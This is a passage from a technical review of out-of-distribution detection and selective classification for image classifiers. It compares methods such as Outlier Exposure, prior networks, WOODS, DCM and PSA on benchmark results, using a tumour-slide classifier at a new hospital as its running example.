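If a score depends only on $q$, a binary classifier that separates training images from outliers gives the same ranking at its optimum. According to Zhu and colleagues, this ranking is the best possible for detecting OOD inputs if the system encounters the same outliers after deployment as in training. The binary classifier needs no class labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a binary classifier trained jointly with an ordinary classifier outperformed Outlier Exposure when only 10% of the familiar images had labels.

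Their main experiments used OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, as the outliers. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10 networks, which is again the share of OOD images accepted.

| OOD test images | Ordinary confidence | Binary classifier | Reject class, product score | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 47.9% | 4.7% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 54.1% |

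The binary classifier was best on house numbers, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than a network trained without outliers. It had probably learned cues that distinguish one image collection from another, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source. The other two outlier-trained methods also use the class probabilities, which helped where those cues failed. Averaged over five combinations of training data and outliers, the three methods were nearly tied, at 18.9% to 19.6%.

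These binary classifiers shared all but their last layer with the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, they accepted an average of 19.6% of OOD images, compared with 23.5% for a binary classifier trained separately.

### Prior networks

In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) train a network to predict a distribution over possible class probabilities. They use the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and a large $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution around that average.

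With three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give an average of one third per class. The first distribution makes every combination of class probabilities equally likely, which suits an unfamiliar slide. The second is concentrated near equal probabilities, which suits a familiar slide that is too blurred to classify. If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the average is the ordinary softmax output, and the energy is $-\log \alpha_0$: −1.10 for the unfamiliar slide and −5.70 for the blurred one.

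The training loss is the KL divergence from a target Dirichlet to the predicted one. The target is flat for outliers and sharply concentrated near the correct class for labelled data. Malinin and Gales score an input by the differential entropy of the predicted Dirichlet, which measures how evenly that distribution is spread.

They tested the idea on MNIST digits, with characters from other alphabets as the unfamiliar inputs. When they added strong noise to the images in both training and testing, an ordinary network's AUROC fell from 98.8% to 58.4%, because its predictions on digits had become uncertain too. The prior network's differential entropy still reached an AUROC of 99.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose classes rarely overlap, differential entropy was at most 0.3 points better than the entropy of the same network's class probabilities.

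The loss does not quite produce the intended behaviour on ambiguous inputs. Suppose there are two classes, and a kind of slide shows tumour half the time, with sharp targets of (990, 10) and (10, 990). The Dirichlet that minimises the average divergence has parameters of about 0.24 each, so its $\alpha_0$ is about 0.5. This is lower than the 2 of a flat distribution, so energy would rank this familiar slide as stranger than an outlier. Differential entropy still works, because the distribution is concentrated near the two certain answers. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) swaps the two distributions in the divergence. The optimum is then the average of the targets' parameters, (500, 500), which gives a distribution concentrated around even odds, as intended.

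### Softer labels for outliers

Wan and colleagues keep the original $C$ classes but object to giving them all the same target probability on outliers. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck more than a cat. Each training step towards a uniform target shrinks the gaps between the bus's logits, and they argue that losing this information about similarity makes outliers harder to separate.

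Their method, AOE, uses the network's own softened prediction as the target. It divides the logits by a learned temperature $T$ between 1 and 10, then applies softmax. For logits of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 turns the probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 into a target of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. One loss pulls the prediction towards this target, and another pulls the target towards uniform. For any temperature above 1, the prediction matches its softened version only when all the logits are equal. For inputs that occur only among the outliers, AOE therefore leads to the same uniform prediction as Outlier Exposure, but pushes towards it more gently.

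The theory is weaker than the experiments. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the separation between familiar inputs and outliers, so a smaller bound for one method would not prove that the method separates them worse. In the range the proof assumes, and with the variance held fixed, the bound actually rises as the outliers' logit gaps shrink, which favours a uniform target.

The table gives FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, for the version that trains the network and the temperature together.

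| Training data | OOD images | Outlier Exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Accuracy on familiar images did not fall. Preserving similarities may explain only part of the largest gain, which was on distant images with CIFAR-100. Random soft labels, which contain no information about similarity, achieved about half that improvement, lowering the same figure to 50.2%. Fixed temperatures of 4.5 and 5.5 performed about as well on average as the learned one, but their results varied far more between runs. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE has little advantage when the training outliers resemble none of the known classes, because the softened targets are then almost uniform.

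### Learned subspaces

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work with the network's internal features instead of its outputs. Their method, RecOE, learns two subspaces, sets of directions that capture most of the variation in familiar features and in outlier features. It projects an input's feature vector $z$ onto each subspace and measures what is lost:

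$$e = \lVert z - UU^{\top}z \rVert^2$$

The columns of $U$ are the subspace's directions. The score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the familiar one. For example, if we ignore the centring of features, let $z = (0.8, 0.6)$, and take the horizontal axis as the familiar subspace and the vertical axis as the outlier subspace, the error is 0.36 in the familiar subspace and 0.64 in the outlier one. The score is therefore 0.28, and the input counts as closer to the familiar data than to the outliers. Training lowers each group's error in its own subspace, and it penalises small errors in the opposite subspace and overlap between the two. Cross-entropy keeps the classes distinct.

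With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar data and outliers from the much larger ImageNet-21K collection, RecOE reached an FPR95 of 36.3% and an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 61.9% and 81.6% for Outlier Exposure. The outlier subspace contributed little to this result, since a version that trained and tested with only the familiar subspace reached an FPR95 of 38.2%.

In a harder test, both datasets came from ImageNet, with 100 classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE lowered FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57%, but it also lowered AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%. It was therefore better at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, but worse on average across thresholds. Shen and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend solely on a diverse outlier collection. The much smaller gain in FPR95 and the loss in AUROC suggest that it depends on one to a considerable extent.

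### A comparison on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* compares several of these targets on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, each showing a healthy leaf or one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers. The table gives AUROC on three other collections and balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the five leaf classes.

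| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 93.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Reject class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

The reject class and Outlier Exposure used the same 1,600 images and the same knowledge that they were outliers, although the study treats the reject class as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers. But the reject-class network started from general ImageNet weights and had an independent yes-or-no output for each class, while Outlier Exposure fine-tuned the already trained leaf classifier at a low learning rate. Independent outputs alone, without any outliers, raised AUROC on flowers to 79.4%, so the reject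 class may not be solely responsible for that network's performance.

The test also favoured a reject class. None of the three collections consists of leaf photographs, so recognising apple leaves would have been enough to reject them. Photographs of an unknown apple disease or of another crop's leaves would be a harder test, closer to the CIFAR-100 images on which Bitterwolf and colleagues' binary classifier failed.

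### Choosing a target

Comparisons of energy fine-tuning with Outlier Exposure disagree even about which is better. The table gives average AUROC.

| Study | Training data | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 85.2% | 88.5% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 88.7% |
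| Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* | Apple leaves | 87.7% | 94.4% |

The studies used different outliers and training schedules, and those choices seem to matter at least as much as the target, so the target can be chosen on practical grounds. A uniform target is the easiest to add to a system that already uses confidence, because it needs no new output and has only one weight to set. Energy fine-tuning also works with an existing classifier and doesn't distort its class probabilities, but its margins must suit the scale of the classifier's logits. The apple-leaf study set the margins to the median energies of held-out familiar images and outliers.

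A reject class is a good choice when the training outliers resemble those expected after deployment, and the product score helps somewhat when they do not. Prior networks are harder to train and make most sense when many familiar inputs are ambiguous. AOE adds no overhead after deployment because the system discards the temperature, while RecOE stores two additional matrices and has so far produced less consistent results.

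A score based on $q$ alone would be a poor choice for the hospital, because training it with the new hospital's slides as outliers would only teach it to detect slides from that hospital. Such scores are also less suited to catching ordinary mistakes. When Malinin and Gales tried to detect the errors of their CIFAR-10 prior network, plain confidence reached an AUROC of 92.2% and differential entropy reached 90.9%.

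## Collecting real examples of unfamiliar inputs

An engineer preparing the tumour classifier for a new hospital could take outliers from two sources. The first is a large public collection of assorted images, which is available before deployment and can serve any hospital. The second is the new hospital's own unannotated slides, which resemble the inputs the classifier will receive but mostly show familiar kinds of tissue. Outlier Exposure uses the first source, and DCM and several related methods use the second.

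### A broad collection of outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers normally and then fine-tuned copies with the confidence loss, usually for ten epochs. For small images, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures scraped from the web. For larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. To keep familiar images and test images out of the outliers, they removed every CIFAR image from the first collection and the images of the standard 1,000-class ImageNet from the second.

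The table gives their 2018 results as FPR95, which here means the share of known images wrongly flagged. The figures are averages over test collections that the networks had not seen in training.

| Training data | Ordinary classifier | After Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
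| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The method also worked on text, with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. At a threshold that catches 90% of unfamiliar texts, the false alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 74.9% to 27.3% for one that rates film reviews.

Variety in the outliers mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to ten classes from CIFAR-100, its AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account how rare outliers are) was 78.5%. With 30 classes it rose to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly helped. But 50,000 of the 80 million images worked nearly as well as the roughly 1% used in the main experiments.

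Outliers that are too easy to recognise can also weaken the detector, because the network may learn only a superficial cue, such as formatting. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by preprocessing the outliers to look more like the training data. Outlier mining goes further by concentrating training on the outliers that are hardest for the network. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it, the network became better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting images of pure noise. An engineer who mines for hard outliers should therefore keep some easy ones.

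Researchers can no longer repeat the CIFAR experiments exactly because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset, whose categories included derogatory terms. Choi and colleagues therefore had to use the network weights that Hendrycks and colleagues had released, so their figures for Outlier Exposure include no measure of variation between training runs.

### Learning from a few outliers

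Much smaller collections can be enough for simpler tasks. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) studied one-class anomaly detection, in which all normal images come from a single class, so the network has no class labels to learn. They trained a binary classifier to separate one class, such as airplanes, from random outliers, then tested whether it rejected 29 other classes from ImageNet. The best earlier method that used no outliers had an average AUROC of 91.6%. The binary classifier beat it with about 256 outliers and reached 97.7% with the full collection.

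One experiment used only a single outlier image. A method that gathers normal images around one point in feature space reached 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes with the best outlier for each class, while the binary classifier scored 26.3%, far below chance, with the worst. The search for these images used test-set performance, so nobody could pick the best outlier this way in practice.

Both limits they found apply to the tumour classifier. The network needed more outliers when the normal data covered many classes. Random photographs were also of little use for detecting manufacturing defects, such as a damaged thread on a screw, and would probably be of as little use for detecting unusual tumours. On the manufacturing defects, methods trained with photographs as outliers reached AUROCs of about 66% to 70%, while the best specialised method reached about 99%.

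Large pretrained models may not need outliers for everyday photographs. Liznerski and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. It compared each image with two phrases, one naming the normal class and the other reading "a photo of something". Without further training, CLIP scored 99.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the score on digits to 96.0%.

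### Unlabelled data from deployment

Once a classifier is in use, it receives a mixture of known and unknown inputs, which researchers call wild data. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, describe it as

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of unknown inputs. The engineer knows neither $\pi$ nor which inputs are unknown. As *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out, the range of possible outliers is too large to label cheaply, whereas a deployed model gathers wild data at no extra cost.

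WOODS, the method Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose, trains a detector to reject as much of the wild data as possible while rejecting at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled training images and keeping the classifier about as accurate as before. Suppose the share of unknown images in the wild data, $\pi$, is 10% and $\alpha$ is 5%. A detector that accepts 95% of known images and every unknown one accepts 95.5% of the wild data. If it learns to reject all the unknown images, that figure falls to 85.5%. It could go lower only by rejecting more known images, which the limit $\alpha$ forbids. The detector therefore learns to reject unknown images even though nobody has separated them from the known ones.

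Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a version of this argument for two classes. The error from limited data grows with $1/\pi$, so it is multiplied by 10 if 10% of the inputs are unknown and by 100 if 1% are. They acknowledge that such bounds are normally uninformative for deep networks, which can memorise even random labels, but argue that weight decay and a low learning rate make memorising harder. WOODS enforces the two conditions by adding a penalty for breaking each one and increasing that penalty's weight if the network keeps breaking it. The engineer therefore has several more settings to choose than with DCM.

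*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) presents ERD, a method that makes several networks disagree about unknown inputs. ERD starts with copies of the trained classifier and picks a different false label for each copy, which it applies to every unlabelled image. One copy of the tumour classifier would learn to label all the new slides as tumour, another as inflamed tissue, and a third as normal. Each copy also continues to train on the labelled data, which contradict the false label on most known slides but not on unknown ones.

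Networks tend to fit contradicted labels late in training. ERD therefore stops training when accuracy on held-out known images starts to fall. By then, the copies should agree on known inputs and disagree on unknown ones. The suspicion score is the total variation distance between two copies' predictions, averaged over all pairs. If one copy gives the three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and another gives 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the distance is 0.85. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network and well-separated clusters of data. They saw the same order of learning in a larger network, with the digits 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as unknown ones.

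For example, a hospital could fine-tune its detector on each week's X-rays to look for a new disease. Experts would examine and label the flagged images during the following week, and the hospital would add them to the training data. This suits an outbreak, in which several patients have the same new condition. However, the classifier would have given the first of them an ordinary diagnosis before the detector had learned anything about the disease.

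DCM needs neither constraints nor several networks, only the confidence loss on the whole mixture.

### Tests on unrelated image collections

To test DCM, Choi and colleagues paired each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four unrelated image collections: house numbers, TinyImageNet, and the scene collections LSUN and iSUN. For each pair, they built an unlabelled uncertainty dataset of 5,000 known and 1,000 unknown images. The test set had the same composition but different images. They fine-tuned a separate network for each pair, so every network trained on 1,000 images from the collection it later had to detect. Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used no images from these collections.

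| Method | Trained on the test collection | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | no | 30.9% | 72.1% | 90.7% | 70.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | no | 6.6% | 59.4% | 98.5% | 81.1% |
| Energy fine-tuning | no | 3.4% | 59.6% | 99.1% | 81.5% |
| WOODS | yes | 4.1% | 12.9% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DCM, confidence score | yes | 1.0% | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
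| DCM, energy score | yes | 0.3% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

(Choi and colleagues' summary table gives WOODS an AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-10, but their results for the four collections average 99.4%.)

DCM's large lead over Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 therefore reflects the data more than the method. Other methods that trained on the same mixtures did nearly as well. On a different network, the average FPR95 for CIFAR-10 was 1.3% for a binary classifier that separated labelled from unlabelled images, 1.0% for ERD and 1.4% for DCM with the energy score. For CIFAR-100, the averages were 7.6% for the binary classifier, 2.6% for ERD and 2.3% for DCM. The binary classifier's average was higher mainly because its results on house numbers varied enormously between runs. ERD took about three times as much computation as DCM.

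Katz-Samuels and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from wild data. With 10% unknown images in the mixture, WOODS's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was only 7.36 points lower than Outlier Exposure's. The gap was 46.5 points in Choi and colleagues' experiments, but the two groups use opposite conventions for FPR95, which makes the figures hard to compare. DCM's lead over WOODS may depend partly on training details, since Choi and colleagues note that WOODS does not randomly crop and flip its unlabelled images.

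DCM was less successful on two other collections, textures and the scenes of Places365. For CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 14.8% on textures and 32.6% on Places365, and for CIFAR-100 it was 46.6% and 67.7%. For CIFAR-100, at least one method that synthesises outliers had a higher AUROC than DCM on each collection, without having seen any test images.

Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment using a vision transformer, a common type of large image network, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data. Each uncertainty dataset contained 20,000 known images and 5,000 unknown ones. The table gives AUROC.

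| Unknown images | Ordinary confidence | Best earlier method | DCM, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 87.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 78.0% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| Scenes (Places) | 78.0% | 91.2% | 95.4% |
| Textures | 79.1% | 88.8% | 98.8% |

The earlier methods again had no access to the test collections. Accuracy on the known classes fell by 0.7 points, from 79.6% to 78.9%, compared with drops of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100.

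### Tests on similar images

The benefit shrank or disappeared when known and unknown images came from similar sources. The table compares ordinary confidence with DCM's confidence score. The third column gives the average number of images from each unknown class in the uncertainty dataset.

| Known | Unknown | Images per unknown class | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, DCM | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, DCM |
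|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.6% | 80.8% | 64.4% | 58.0% |
| Half of CIFAR-10 | Other half | 100 | 75.7% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 86.8% | 87.6% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half | 10 | 75.4% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

DCM raised AUROC by five or six points with about 100 images per unknown class, but made little difference to it with ten. In one of the ten-image cases, it also flagged many more known images as unknown than the original classifier did. Ten images may be too few to learn what an unfamiliar class looks like, but four results are not enough to establish a rule.

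The TinyImageNet result appears to contradict this explanation. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so DCM saw only about five images of each, yet its FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the known data was 2.6%. Image style probably explains this. The TinyImageNet pictures in this test had all been cropped and shrunk in the same way, and a network that learns to recognise the effects of that processing can reject them without learning any of their classes. A network can't use this shortcut to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The binary classifier's results fit this account. It was almost perfect on most of the unrelated collections, but on the two halves of CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 61.0%, far below the untouched network's 75.4%.

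Outlier Exposure did much better with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, reaching an FPR95 of 28.3% and an AUROC of 93.1%. Its outliers came from the web collection that had once included the CIFAR images, so the network had trained on a huge variety of pictures in a similar style. With the datasets swapped, its FPR95 was 63.5%, barely better than the ordinary classifier's, possibly because many of its outliers resembled one of the 100 known classes.

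DCM also lowered accuracy more on some of these tests. With half of CIFAR-100 as the known data, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 71.8%. AUROC fell as well, so an engineer would have done better not to apply DCM to that classifier. Choi and colleagues present the result as a success because DCM beat the binary classifier and ERD, which reached 71.3%.

### The share of unknown inputs

Real deployment data may contain far fewer unknown inputs than one in six. In theory this hardly affects DCM. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the confidence that minimises the loss on known inputs is 0.82 if half the uncertainty dataset is unknown and 0.70 if only 1% is. For unknown inputs it is 0.10 in both cases, so a threshold could still separate known and unknown inputs.

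In practice, when a smaller share of the unlabelled images are unknown, the classifier has fewer examples to learn from and each training step does less to make it unsure on them. Choi and colleagues varied the share on the split versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that every method improved as it rose. ERD's results on the halves of CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. Țifrea and colleagues reported an AUROC of 81% when half the unlabelled images were unknown, while Choi and colleagues' rerun with one sixth gave 71.3%, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, which applies WOODS to plant images, also treats the share as an important factor.

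### Training on the test images

A hospital without earlier slides from the right source could fine-tune on the batch it wants to classify, which Choi and colleagues call the transductive variant. Its average FPR95 over the four unrelated collections was 4.0% for CIFAR-10 and 10.1% for CIFAR-100, compared with 1.9% and 4.6% when the uncertainty dataset was separate from the test set.

Lowering confidence on the known test images does only modest harm, probably because the network also trains on the exact unknown images it must detect. The hospital would have to wait for a full batch and then for fine-tuning before it got any answers. For the next batch, it would have to repeat the process or accept that the network had not trained on those slides.

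### Sorting the unlabelled data

In DCM, the uncertainty dataset can include known inputs only if similar ones appear in the labelled data. This condition may not hold in Choi and colleagues' example of unannotated data from a new hospital. If that hospital's stain looks different, none of the labelled slides look like the new ones, and the network can lower its loss by giving low-confidence predictions on every slide with the new stain.

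*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a benchmark with this problem. The labelled data are CIFAR-10, and the unlabelled data are TinyImageNet, which includes photographs of some CIFAR-10 classes in a different style. The benchmark sorts test images by content, so a TinyImageNet photograph of a known class counts as known. Training with Outlier Exposure on all the unlabelled images gave an AUROC of 88.9% and an FPR95 of 50.5%, which is the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of known images are accepted. A network trained without the unlabelled data did better, with an AUROC of 92.9% and an FPR95 of 46.0%.

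Several methods from 2025 try to separate the known from the unknown inputs in wild data. *Medix* (2025) uses robust statistics of the training gradients. *LoD* (2025) deliberately gives the wild data noisy labels and looks at differences in the loss, an idea close to ERD's false labels. Peng and colleagues' method, PSA, uses the energy score and allows for doubtful cases:

1. It trains on the labelled data for 30 epochs and records the energies of the labelled images.
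2. It adds an unlabelled image to the labelled data if its energy is lower than that of 90% of the labelled images, and uses the network's prediction as its label.
3. It treats an unlabelled image as an outlier if its energy is higher than that of 70% of the labelled images.
4. It discards the rest for the time being and sorts all the unlabelled images again in each later epoch, using the same two thresholds.
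5. After the last epoch, it trains again on the final selection.

PSA lowered FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark to 13.1% and raised AUROC to 97.5%, with no loss of accuracy. Two earlier methods, which grouped the images into clusters and discarded none, had FPR95s of 36.2% and 22.8%. When Peng and colleagues removed the discard group from PSA, its FPR95 rose to 20.5%. With CIFAR-100 as the labelled data, PSA improved less on Outlier Exposure. Its FPR95 was 60.4%, compared with 80.1% for Outlier Exposure.

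PSA's thresholds can mistake many known images for outliers. If known unlabelled images had the same energies as the labelled ones when PSA sets the thresholds, it would treat 30% of them as outliers and only 10% as known. Slides with an unfamiliar stain would probably have higher energies, so PSA would treat even more of them as outliers. Later training can correct some of these mistakes, but only if the thresholds are suitable. Peng and colleagues got stable results on CIFAR-10 when they kept the 90% cut-off and set the outlier threshold between the 70th and 90th percentiles of the labelled images' energies. With one poor pair of thresholds, the network accepted 87.4% of OOD images, almost twice as many as the network trained without the unlabelled data.

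## Using the model's own mistakes to train abstention

For selective classification, an engineer with labelled data does not have to guess which inputs are unknown, because the labels reveal which ones the classifier gets wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore build DCM's uncertainty dataset from the classifier's own mistakes:

1. They train the classifier in the usual way.
2. They run it on labelled data held out from training and separate its right answers from its wrong ones.
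3. They continue training, with cross-entropy on the original training data and the held-out examples it got right, and the confidence loss on those it got wrong.

Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images classifies 95% of 5,000 held-out images correctly. Those 4,750 images are added to the training data, and the 250 it misclassified become the uncertainty dataset. Held-out images are used because a large network often classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, which leaves few mistakes to collect.

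DCM uses the labels of those 250 images only to establish that the network misclassified them, and it trains the network to be less confident in those wrong answers. The obvious alternative is to fine-tune on all 5,000 images with their correct labels, which teaches the network the right answers.

### How mistakes lower confidence

Most mistakes resemble images that the network gets right, so both losses act on similar inputs. The earlier formula for the optimum, $s = (a\,p + \lambda b/C)/(a + \lambda b)$, still applies if $a$ is the share of some kind of image in the labelled data and $b$ its share of the mistakes. The ratio $b/a$ is then roughly the error rate on that kind of image divided by the overall error rate. With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$, certain labels and an overall error rate of 5%, the formula gives:

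| Error rate on this kind of image | Optimal confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Confidence falls as the error rate rises, which is what abstention requires. But the network has to generalise from very few mistakes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each training step takes 256 images from the uncertainty dataset, which would contain only about 260. The network would therefore train on nearly every mistake at every step and could memorise them. The separation theorem gives no guarantee here, because mistakes overlap with images that the network gets right.

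### Four tests under distribution shift

Choi and colleagues collected the networks' mistakes on familiar data, then tested the networks on data that had changed. CIFAR-10-C adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, to CIFAR-10 images. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Camelyon17 tests networks on tissue images from hospitals that were not in the training data. FMoW contains satellite photographs of 62 categories of land use, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018.

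The comparison included two methods that add an abstention output. Deep Gamblers trains it with a loss modelled on betting, and Self-Adaptive Training uses targets that combine the true labels with the network's past predictions. The table gives percentage accuracy at 90% coverage, with the standard error over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | Waterbirds | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
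| Plain confidence | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 88.2 ± 0.0 | 70.4 ± 4.8 | 55.2 ± 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning on held-out data | 61.9 ± 0.2 | 89.0 ± 0.5 | 75.4 ± 4.2 | 56.0 ± 0.9 |
| Deep Gamblers | 61.4 ± 0.1 | 88.6 ± 0.2 | 72.1 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 0.2 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 61.4 ± 0.1 | 88.9 ± 0.1 | 71.9 ± 0.8 | 55.1 ± 0.4 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 61.8 ± 0.1 | 88.4 ± 0.0 | 74.0 ± 5.2 | 60.7 ± 0.1 |
| DCM | 64.1 ± 0.2 | 89.5 ± 0.3 | 82.5 ± 1.2 | 56.2 ± 1.4 |

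DCM clearly leads on CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17. Its lead on Waterbirds is small, and Self-Adaptive Training does better there when the system has to be 95% accurate, with 70.0% coverage against DCM's 66.5%. On FMoW, DCM's gains over the plain network and fine-tuning are within the error bars. The ensemble does much better than all three but takes five times as much computation.

The formula may partly explain the FMoW result. The network gets about 42% of familiar images wrong, so mistakes are too common to be characteristic of any particular kind of image. Choi and colleagues also reduced $\lambda$ to 0.1 on this dataset after trying six values on familiar data. With these numbers, the optimal confidence is 0.84 for images with an 80% error rate and 0.98 for those with a 10% rate.

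An engineer could also use the mistakes to train a separate classifier to predict whether the network's answer is right from its class probabilities. This did not help on the unseen hospitals, where accuracy at 90% coverage was 70.5%, almost the same as with plain confidence. The second classifier can use only the information already in the probabilities, whereas DCM changes the network that produces them.

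### The unseen hospitals

The Camelyon17 results are the closest to the tumour classifier's situation. All figures are percentages.

| Unseen hospitals | Plain | Fine-tuning | Deep Gamblers | DCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 28.2 ± 5.4 | 23.6 ± 2.0 | 31.6 ± 8.5 | 11.5 ± 2.1 |
| Accuracy at 99% coverage | 68.8 ± 4.4 | 73.5 ± 4.0 | 70.1 ± 7.3 | 79.7 ± 1.1 |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy | 21.8 ± 7.8 | 21.6 ± 6.5 | 31.9 ± 8.0 | 40.3 ± 7.5 |
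| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 2.4 ± 0.4 | 3.8 ± 3.1 | 5.8 ± 4.0 | 9.7 ± 2.9 |

A hospital that wanted 95% of the model's answers to be right could use DCM for about two fifths of its cases, compared with about a fifth for the plain network. The error bars for DCM and Deep Gamblers overlap on this measure. If the hospital wanted 99%, pathologists would still have to read nine in ten images.

(The plain network's accuracy without abstention, 63.1%, does not fit its 68.8% at 99% coverage, since withholding 1% of answers can raise accuracy by less than a point. The table therefore starts at 99% coverage. Choi and colleagues also describe the unseen data as coming from two hospitals in one place and from only one of them in another.)

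DCM could be ahead because it abstains on the right images or because it makes fewer mistakes before abstaining. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses an upper bound that helps separate the two. If a classifier is right on a share $A$ of all inputs, the best possible ranking puts every wrong answer last, so its accuracy at coverage $c$ is 100% when $c \le A$ and $A/c$ otherwise.

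DCM correctly classified 78.7% of the images from unseen hospitals, so its accuracy at 90% coverage could be at most 87.4%, if it abstained only on images it got wrong. It reached 82.5%, 4.9 points short. Fine-tuning correctly classified 72.8% and reached 75.4% at the same coverage, 5.5 points short of its maximum of 80.9%. DCM's seven-point lead at this coverage therefore comes almost entirely from classifying more images correctly. Its ranking of images by confidence matters more when the system abstains often. Averaged over all levels of coverage, DCM's accuracy falls about 6 points short of its maximum, and fine-tuning's about 12.

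It is less clear why DCM's answers were better. Camelyon17 has only two classes, so pushing a wrong answer towards 50/50 also pushes it towards the right one. That could explain an improvement over the plain network, but it is a weaker explanation for an improvement over fine-tuning, which trains on the right answers directly. Fine-tuning continues on the held-out images alone, while DCM also keeps the original training images, which may help preserve what the network has already learned.

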